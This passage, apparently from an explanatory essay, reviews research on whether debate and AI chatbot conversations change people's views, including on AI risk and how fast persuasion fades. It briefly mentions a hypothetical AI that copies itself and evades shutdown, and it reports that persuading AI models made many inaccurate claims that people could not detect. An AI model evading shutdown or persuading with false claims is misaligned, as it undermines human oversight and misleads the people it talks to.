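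Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement.

People can state an argument without finding it persuasive, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics as a group and three were dissatisfied. Seven of the sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was not.

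### Why the two sides stayed apart

The two sides may have understood each other but disagreed about what AI will do in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them.

A good crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate a lot, on average, given how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks some reassuring development has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates average 25%, as they must if the person's forecasts are consistent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that such a question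 gives 5 to 10% as much information as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the people in each group had a question that was at least this informative to them.

One of the best cruxes for reducing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if testers found this, and concerned participants would worry less if years of further progress went by without it. But learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

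Sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unconvincing, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. More hours of theory would probably not have persuaded them, but a single well-documented test result might.

Sceptics can consistently expect to move only so far, however. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also believe there is a 20% chance of soon raising that estimate to 1%, because that chance alone implies a present estimate of at least 0.2%. Any single crux will therefore look weak to a confident sceptic, even one who would react strongly to an unwelcome answer. Participants may also have pictured different events for the same question. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned person might imagine one defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless technicality.

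Disagreement about the longer term explained more of the gap between the two groups. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

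The groups gave similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups differ mainly over timing and severity. But this question used a different period and a different list of outcomes, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the agreement. When the researchers kept the 2100 deadline and asked only about AI killing more than 60% of people, the groups were still far apart, at 1% for sceptics and 32% for concerned participants.

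A low risk estimate did not always mean a lack of concern. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one sceptic wrote. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters and experts made different forecasts, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the major threats to humanity. Someone trying to win support for AI safety work might therefore not need to raise a sceptic's estimate.

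The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as many large mammals did after humans spread. The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future.

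Commenters on the institute's summary disputed this last point. One argued that it is a difference in worldview only if the concerned also trust long arguments on other subjects, and that otherwise they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so the concerned had to argue this way. The study covered only AI, so it can't settle the disagreement.

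For both groups, whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030 was also a highly informative crux. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, though some may want to agree with their friends. Either way, a person who argues alone with a stranger for eight weeks may be waiting to see what trusted colleagues think.

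### What has happened since

Nobody appears to have asked the participants of either project for new estimates of AI risk. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* checks some of the tournament's short-term forecasts and reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for experts.

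These results bear on another commenter's argument about the 2023 project, that a case for AI risk is probably weak if it fails to move people chosen for their record of good predictions. Their record is less impressive on AI than on politics. But their errors don't vindicate the concerned group, because the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions resolved so far, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

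The closest thing to a repeat survey comes from a separate panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how much 264 experts and superforecasters thought AI will have changed society by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again about nine months later. On a scale where the top score of 10 matches the rise of humans, superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, halving the gap between them. Both groups moved in the same direction without an organised debate, which suggests that watching AI improve changed views more than arguing about it had. However, the question was about the size of AI's impact, which could be good.

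The panel's risk estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within a five-year period. The estimate was 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament said 12%, with no condition on the speed of progress. The experts are different people, so the comparison can't show that anyone became less worried, but it gives no sign of a general rise in worry.

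### Why the interviews and the debates seem to disagree

The results differ partly because the studies measured change differently. In the 2023 project, 15 of the 22 participants altered their forecasts, not counting the typing error. If the institute had emailed them Gates's question about lasting effects instead of asking for numbers, many could truthfully have said yes, and the project might have looked as persuasive as the interviews. If Gates had asked for a probability before and after each interview, the average might hardly have moved.

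The participants also differed in how much they had already thought about AI risk. The sceptics had studied it and defended their forecasts of it in the tournament, and the concerned participants worked on it. Most of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and probably few had had to defend an estimate of the risk, so an hour-long interview could still give them a new idea.

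Gates presented only the case for concern, and the researchers had to think of objections on the spot. In the debates, both sides faced prepared opponents. A debate between equally able sides might improve everyone's reasoning without changing the average view, so a small shift doesn't prove that the hours were useless. The debaters also belonged to a named side, while a researcher talking privately to an interviewer had no teammates to let down.

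The number of hours explains little about how much people's views changed. The median sceptic spent at least 80 times as long on the subject as one of Gates's interviewees did in conversation, and the sceptics' median moved by 0.02 points. But the studies differ in too many ways to show how much an extra hour would change the views of someone new to the subject.

### Courses and reading groups

AI safety courses and reading groups could help show whether hours of discussion change views of AI risk. Participants discuss set readings for weeks, so they get discussion as long as the debates, and they are often newer to the subject. No course or group appears to have published participants' risk estimates from before and after, with a comparison group.

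A simple before-and-after survey of an AI safety course would be hard to interpret, because people who sign up are usually curious or worried already, and those who find the arguments weak may drop out before the last session.

A course with more applicants than places could avoid this by choosing participants at random. The organisers would ask all applicants for a risk estimate before the course and again six months later, including those who missed out and those who quit. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 25 points in their estimates, the study would have a good chance of detecting an average difference of seven points between the groups. It would need more people to detect the smaller effects that careful studies of persuasion usually find.

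## Is it the conversation that persuades, or the information in it?

Courses, interviews and doorstep conversations give people new information as well as someone to talk to, so their results can't show which of the two changes minds. This is hard to test with human persuaders. Ruth, the imaginary canvasser, can't repeat her conversation with Paul and leave out only the sympathy, and another canvasser would handle it differently.

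Researchers can test this question with chatbots. They can have one AI model talk with thousands of people, change a single instruction, such as whether it may use evidence, and compare the results. They can also have the same model write its case as a fixed text for people who cannot reply.

### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

This line of research began with Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI model summed up each answer in one statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The person then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to those reasons with evidence. A control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic,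 such as cats and dogs.

Among 2,044 people who believed a conspiracy theory, conversations with an AI reduced that belief by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 would typically have ended at about 64. In the first experiment, the effect was still there ten days and two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories the AI had not discussed also fell.

*Science* later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the paper's public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, in which the reduction of about 20% and the two-month result both held. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his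 students at Dartmouth College also reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

The standardised effects in the two original experiments were 0.79 and 1.15, compared with 0.16 for the Miami canvassing, but this comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage. The chatbot researchers analysed only people who rated their theory at 50 or more, so the starting answers were close together, with a standard deviation of roughly 15 points in their later work. A 13-point effect then gives a *d* of nearly 0.9. If the answers had been spread over the whole scale, with a standard deviation of 25, *d* would be about 0.5. The chatbot researchers also collected ratings straight after the conversation, in the same survey, whereas the Miami researchers waited at least three days and disguised their questions.

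### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments on why the conversations worked. In the first, 1,290 American believers talked with a GPT-4 model, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
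| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but then used analogies, stories about false beliefs and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the original dialogue.

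Even the 3.8 points may overstate what the AI achieved without evidence. People chosen for their high scores tend to score a little lower when tested again, whatever happens in between. In the second experiment, people who chatted about an unrelated topic fell by 1.4 points.

The results also count against rapport as the main cause. When the researchers told the AI to inform rather than persuade, it used about as much evidence but far less warmth and far fewer appeals to common ground, and belief fell just as much. Across four versions of the conversation, heavier use of evidence and expert sources went with larger falls in belief, while rapport, stories and appeals to empathy showed no clear relationship. This second result is only a correlation, because the AI adapted its messages to what each person said.

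People who changed their minds mostly credited the AI's facts and logic. Their accounts are weak evidence, since later experiments contradicted what voters said had mattered in their conversations with deep canvassers.

The experiment's main weakness is its small size. Each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about six or seven points or more, over half the original dialogue's effect. So the experiment rules out warmth, length or apparent neutrality as the main reason the dialogues work, but any of them could still add two or three points. The version without evidence also changed several things at once. It lost facts, sources and precision, and gained analogies and emotional appeals that may have been poor.

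Who delivers the evidence seems to matter less than the evidence itself. *Just the Facts* pools three experiments and finds that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, by about two points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. But even people with fairly low trust moved by 10.7 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested the question directly with 955 people and found that conspiracy beliefs fell by a similar amount when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

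### A dialogue against a fixed text

In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 903 believers had the full dialogue, now with the newer GPT-5.2, received a single message from the AI, or had a conversation on an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue and 11.8 after the single message. After comparing both with the unrelated conversation, Costello and colleagues estimated that the message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth may therefore add a good deal or nothing.

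More people dropped out of the dialogue (5%) than out of the single-message group (1%), which could have made the dialogue look more effective than it was. When the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had not changed their mind at all, the single message had about 82% of the dialogue's effect.

However, the AI wrote the single message after reading the person's description of the theory and their reasons for believing it, so each reader got an answer to their own case. The experiment shows that several rounds of conversation are not essential, but not that one article for everybody would do as well. The researchers measured belief only immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the message's effect lasts as long as the dialogue's.

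A much larger project found a clearer advantage for conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on one issue from 0 to 100, before and after talking with an AI instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Other participants only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

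Conversation with a model shifted opinions substantially more than a message from the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's message shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and conversation with it shifted them 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinions by 6.9 points and conversation shifted them 3.6 points further. They describe these gains as 41% and 52%, but 2.9 is 48% of 6.1, so the 41% presumably rests on a slightly different estimate.

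When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. They report no one-month result for people who read the fixed message, so the experiment can't show whether conversation was still more persuasive. If the message's effect had faded at the same rate, a 2.9-point lead would have shrunk to little more than one point.

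The comparison also mixes the effect of conversation with the effect of more exposure. A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, so people in the nine-minute conversations spent much more time on the subject and probably saw more arguments.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no advantage for conversation. In two experiments in May 2024, about 3,700 Americans received arguments against their own views on immigration or on how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 delivered the arguments in one of four ways:

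- one general message
- one message adapted to the person's background
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview, a method from counselling in which the interviewer offers no arguments and helps people find their own reasons to change

All four approaches mostly worked, moving attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The general message did about as well as the adapted one and the six-turn argument. The motivational interview, which the researchers had expected to work best, was often the weakest and had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration.

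Hackenburg and colleagues say that their results contrast sharply with those of Argyle and colleagues, but the two studies may not conflict. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences between methods of about 1.5 points or more. If conversation were 45% more persuasive than a message that moved people by three points, its lead would be about 1.4 points, which their experiments could easily have missed. The interview's weak result is harder to dismiss. The interview included listening and reflective questions but no new information.

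Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, compared the two formats over a longer period. They recruited 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. One group discussed the myth they believed most strongly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, for three rounds. Another group read a textbook-style passage about their strongest myth, which took about as long, and the rest chatted with the AI about something neutral.

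| Time since the session | Dialogue's lead over neutral chat (points) | Textbook's lead over neutral chat (points) | Dialogue's lead over textbook (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 26.8 | 9.8 |
| Ten days | 29.1 | 16.9 | 12.2 |
| Two months | 20.0 | 11.9 | 8.1 |

The dialogue's lead over the textbook was no longer statistically significant at two months, and Corbett and Tangen conclude that the two had converged. The figures support this only weakly. The lead shrank only from 9.8 points to 8.1, and the later estimate is less precise because some people did not return. With so few participants, the true lead at two months could be anything from about zero to 17 points.

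Both formats lost much more of their lead over the neutral chat, partly because belief also fell in the neutral group, from 85 to 75, although nobody had corrected their myths. Some decline was likely because the study used each person's highest-rated myth. The dialogue and the textbook passage differed in more than format, because the AI answered each person's own reasons, while everyone with the same myth read the same passage.

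Across all four projects, a text produced at least about two-thirds of the dialogue's immediate effect:

| Study | Fixed text | Text's effect as a share of the dialogue's |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200-word message | 66–71% |
| Corbett and Tangen | Textbook passage of similar length | 73% |
| Costello and colleagues, *Just the Facts* | One message that answers the person's reasons | 79% |
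| Argyle and colleagues | One general message | about 100% |

Most of a chatbot conversation's persuasive effect therefore seems to come from its content. The remaining third or less could come from the exchange itself, the extra time and information, or answers that fit the person. None of the four studies completely separates these explanations.

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, came closer by teaching people the same five arguments and five facts about recycling or public transport through an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. People rated the chatbot experience highest, and it made the topic seem more important to them. But game players rated their own learning lower than essay readers did, yet scored higher on a quiz a day later.

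Conversation may therefore increase how much people care about a subject more than how much they know about it. The evidence is thin because the researchers relied partly on people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed.

### Facts on political questions

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions about how to persuade. The most effective set told it to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to use deep canvassing or to appeal to the person's moral values worked less well than only telling it to be persuasive.

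The more factual claims the AI made under a given instruction, the more persuasive it was, by about 0.3 points per claim. This helps to estimate how much of conversation's lead over the 200-word message came from information. The average conversation across the three experiments contained 5.6 claims. If the message contained three, the extra claims would explain less than one point of a lead of about three. This estimate is rough because the number of claims varied a lot between models, but it suggests that the exchange itself, or the chance to answer a person's objections, also contributed to the lead.

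The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. An updated version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of its success at persuading rather than the cause, since another model was no more persuasive when told to make information up than when told to use real information. Still, a person can leave such a conversation with a changed opinion and several new false beliefs while feeling better informed.

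### Why did stories work on the doorstep?

In the deep canvassing trials on immigration, conversations with personal stories changed attitudes, while arguments alone had no detectable effect. The chatbot experiments seem to show the opposite. One way to reconcile them is that people's feelings about a group and their beliefs about facts change by different routes. A story about a friend who can't get a driving licence makes it easier to sympathise with immigrants, but it isn't evidence about a September 11 conspiracy theory, whereas the melting point of steel is.

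Several results fit this idea. The AI's stories and appeals to empathy did little to weaken conspiracy beliefs. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, people's opinions on an issue moved towards their opponents', but they didn't come to see those opponents as more reasonable or worthy of respect. The exception was the two kinds of conversation about schools, which increased respect. The researchers think this may be because the AI often argued for tolerance, so the content could explain this result too.

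By contrast, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that factual conversations weakened belief in those theories among 1,224 participants and improved the views of those who had started with unfavourable views of Jews. Facts can apparently change feelings about a group, at least when those feelings rest partly on a false claim.

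A second problem is that the proposed division between facts and feelings can't explain why different methods changed similar outcomes. The doorstep stories raised support for policies as well as sympathy, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that information worked best at changing policy opinions, including on immigration.

Differences in how the facts were presented may explain more. Volunteer canvassers spent about five minutes on arguments from a script. A chatbot can respond to almost any reason a person gives with specific evidence, within seconds. *Just the Facts* concludes that people might be about as effective if they had comparable evidence, which volunteers on a doorstep rarely have. The canvassing studies also waited at least a week before measuring opinions, and a small effect of arguments might already have faded by then.

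Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test deep canvassing as canvassers practise it. Their deep canvassing instructions told the AI to draw out the person's views before presenting arguments, and a separate set covered storytelling. An AI also has no immigrant friend to talk about, although in the earlier chatbot study of prejudice, telling a specific immigrant's story was associated with larger changes.

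The division between facts and feelings is probably real but not absolute. To test it properly, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a conversation with evidence or one with stories on the same subject, then measure their factual beliefs and their feelings about the group some weeks later. No published experiment appears to have done this.

### Which kind of view is AI risk?

A risk estimate is a belief about what will happen, so on this evidence it should respond more to information than to rapport. The sceptical forecasters' wish for real demonstrations also supports this. There is also no obvious group for people to feel warmer towards, because nobody has yet suffered an AI catastrophe.

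But the evidence on AI risk is more mixed than the evidence on conspiracy theories. A chatbot that argues about the moon landings can draw on photographs, physics and thousands of witnesses, nearly all of which support the same conclusion. On AI risk it would have forecasts, laboratory tests and arguments that experts dispute, and it could use them to argue persuasively for either a high or a low estimate. The conspiracy experiments show that good evidence can change the minds of firm believers, but not how much mixed evidence would change anyone's views, or in which direction.

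Information may also change people's estimates of AI risk without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI tried to win support for petitions. Versions of the AI that taught people more also changed their attitudes more, but did not change their behaviour more. Versions that were good at changing attitudes were not especially good at getting people to act. Similarly, Marta, the imaginary pharmacist, signed a petition because of her sister, not because of the article.

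## How fast do the effects fade, and do they survive counterarguments?

Most changes of view shrink by half or more within a month, though some last in part for much longer. The effect of television advertisements for a governor of Texas disappeared within a week, while newspaper opinion pieces kept about half of their effect for a month. In the longest follow-up of conversations with an AI, about a seventh of the effect remained after roughly ten months. Opposing arguments can undo a change sooner, but people who have already heard those arguments and a reply to them tend to resist them better.

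### Why a changed view slips back

Effects may fade because people forget the message, but people can also forget a message and keep the opinion it gave them. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways of forming an opinion. Some people answer a question from whatever they happen to remember at the time, so a message affects their answer only while they remember it. Others form an opinion as they receive each message, and that opinion can last after they forget the reasons for it.

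Marta, the imaginary pharmacist, raised her estimate of AI risk from 5% to 15% after reading an article. If she considered whether the argument was sound, she may still say 15% a year later without being able to explain why. If she only skimmed the article, she may say 15% that evening because it is fresh in her mind, then return to 5% within a month.

The best-known theory of this difference is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo set out in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. In the model, people who find a subject engaging weigh the arguments, while others go by surface features such as the number of arguments or the source's reputation. It predicts that views formed by careful thought last longer.

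There is less evidence for that prediction than its fame suggests. Hill and colleagues note that a review of it covered only a few studies, some of them flawed. In experiments in the 1960s and 1970s, opinion changes usually disappeared within days or weeks. To make them last, researchers had to take steps such as having people write out their reactions or having a "gruff and stern" voice deliver the message.

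The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman provide some better support. They gave people strong arguments about limiting urban growth, and 21 days later most of the change in opinion had faded. It lasted only among the few people who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think hard. Researchers can't assign that trait at random, so the difference may instead come from better memory or more interest in politics.

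People may also drift back to the views of those around them. Marta reads the article once but has lunch with her colleagues every day. If they think AI risk is science fiction, she hears the old view far more often than the new one. The experiments described here did not record what participants' friends and colleagues thought, so their results can't separate social influence from forgetting.

Alexander Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* raises the possibility that immediate answers include a demand effect (participants giving the answers they think researchers want) that is gone weeks later. If so, some of the decline is not lost persuasion, and the later figure is closer to the real change.

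### Advertisements fade within days

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let political scientists decide at random when his television advertisements would start in each of 18 media markets and how many would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, polled voters by telephone throughout, without mentioning the advertisements.

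*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in the weeks when the advertisements ran. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, which is close to zero. The main advertisement showed sweeping landscapes and Texans in schools and doctors' offices while Perry said he was proud of the state. It gave viewers little to think through, so the elaboration likelihood model would predict that its effect would fade quickly. Perry was also familiar to voters, who had an earlier opinion of him to return to.

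Hill and colleagues estimated how much of a campaign advertisement's effect is lost each day. They matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign to the advertisements that had run in each person's area. Per viewing, an advertisement from the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as one from the previous six weeks. They estimated that the effect halved about every four days. In the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives, it halved every one to two days.

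The half-life depends heavily on the curve that researchers fit to the data. Hill and colleagues estimated 11 days from the presidential interviews when they assumed that a fixed proportion of the effect disappears each day, and two days from the same interviews when they used a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. The second curve fitted slightly better, and with it 5 to 10% of the effect remained after six weeks. Hill and colleagues had no control over where campaigns advertised and had to adjust for it statistically, so the Texas experiment is stronger evidence that the effect faded, though it can't show how quickly from one day to the next.

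Hill and colleagues estimate that advertising had a larger immediate effect in lower-level races than in the presidential race, but that the larger effect faded faster. If one candidate's advertisements reached each voter twice a day and the other's once, the advantage would be worth 2.5 points that day in the lower-level races and 0.5 points in the presidential race. After six weeks of such advertising, the totals would be nearly the same, at 2.6 and 2.9 points. They suggest that people who care little about a race answer based on whatever they saw last. The same might be true of the newcomers at the Harvard talk, whose estimates rose most.

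A short-lived effect can still change what people do if they act before it fades. Using county election results, Hill and colleagues found that advertisements shown on the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect on actual votes as earlier ones. They conclude that votes in lower-level races "can be rented in these elections but not bought". A speaker who hands out a petition at the end of a talk on AI risk would reach the audience when the effect is strongest, while one who emailed the same petition a month later might find most of the effect gone. Campaigners who measure their success early can therefore overestimate it, and the Scholars Strategy Network warns that voters have often forgotten early persuasion by Election Day.

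Some effects of the news last for weeks. Reports of American deaths reduced support for the Iraq War, and Hill and colleagues estimated from another study's graph that this effect had a half-life of about 30 days.

### Opinion pieces keep about half their effect

Unlike many advertisements, opinion pieces give reasons. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned about 3,600 Americans recruited online to read one of five published op-eds or none. All five argued for libertarian positions, on rail spending, climate change, a flat income tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. Most people spent two to four minutes reading.

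Each article immediately moved opinion on its own subject by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, and had almost no effect on opinion about the other subjects. On a broader measure that combined several questions, the effects ranged from a *d* of 0.28 for climate change to 0.70 for Wall Street. About half of each effect remained after ten days. There was hardly any further loss by day 30, although Coppock and colleagues had expected the decline to continue.

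Coppock and colleagues suggest that an article brings certain considerations to mind, an effect that fades, and also supplies information, which stays. Marta might feel for an hour after reading that AI is frighteningly out of control, and a week later no longer feel it but still know that an AI system can pursue a goal nobody intended. They did not test this explanation, and a demand effect could explain the fading equally well.

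Of those who started, 84% answered the second survey and 69% answered the third. The article a person had read had no detectable effect on whether they came back. Because people might have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, the researchers gave some participants an unrelated distraction in the second survey.

A parallel experiment with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics, financiers and other professionals found smaller effects, about half of which also remained after ten days. These professionals presumably knew more about the policies and had heard more of the arguments. Democrats moved in the same direction as Republicans, but less on average.

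Coppock and colleagues think their figures may be an upper limit for newspaper readers, who can skip an article when they dislike the headline. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose scholars wrote four of the five articles. The institute paid the participants and agreed in advance that the researchers could publish any result.

### An AI against champion debaters

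Conversations take more effort than reading an article, so their effects might be expected to last longer. The study with the longest follow-up is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Its lead author also led the earlier British study of 707 political issues.

In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The researchers told the persuading AI to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the earlier British study.

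The researchers also recruited strong human opponents. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the most persuasive could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
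| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 champion debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement afterwards was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

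### Many claims, true or false

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The limit also cut the number of factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

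However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, so the debaters must have made about 4.6 afterwards, yet they matched an AI that made 12. Either they chose better claims, or something else about talking to them made up the difference. The limit on the AI also changed the length, speed and content of its messages together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

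Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much participants felt their partner had made things up, and people who heard more false claims felt they had learned as much. The researchers did not randomly assign persuaders to be truthful or not, so this evidence is correlational, but it agrees with the earlier British study.

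The human persuaders reported that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, which is further evidence against a general advantage for stories.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation. Talking to professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity, increased it by 7 pence.

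### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. Of those in the three policy experiments, 2,782 rated the same positions again five to ten months after their conversations (a median of ten months).

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up | Plausible range at follow-up | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
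| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the humans, a statistically significant lead. But the uncertainty ranges are too wide to show that a larger share of the AI's persuasive effect lasts than of the humans'. The share that lasts could be anywhere from 3% to 26% for the AI, and from zero to about a quarter for the humans.

The elaboration likelihood model would predict that the AI's effects faded faster than the humans', because long messages that arrive instantly leave people less time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that they did. Perhaps participants thought harder about the AI's messages than the researchers supposed. The follow-up also makes it less likely that the immediate effects came only from participants trying to please the researchers, because participants would have had little reason to keep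 doing so after most of a year.

About four and a half months after the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and found that neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable lasting effect on donations. They had not preregistered this follow-up, so they had more freedom than usual in how they analysed it, though they used the same statistical models as before.

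### Why a single half-life does not work

The earlier British study found that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect lost the same fraction each day, its half-life would be 20 to 24 days. Even with a 24-day half-life, less than 0.02% would remain after 300 days. The AI's 12.9-point effect would shrink to about 0.002 points, but the researchers found 1.9.

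A constant rate of fading based on the later result doesn't match the earlier study either. If 14% of the effect remains after 300 days, the half-life is about 106 days, and 82% should remain after a month, about twice what the earlier study found.

Both figures fit a fast loss followed by a slow one. If 60% of the effect disappears in the first month and the rest then halves every six months, 40% remains after one month and 14% after ten. The effects of the opinion pieces and the presidential advertisements faded in the same way. Memory for simple facts, the source of Hill and colleagues' curves, probably does too.

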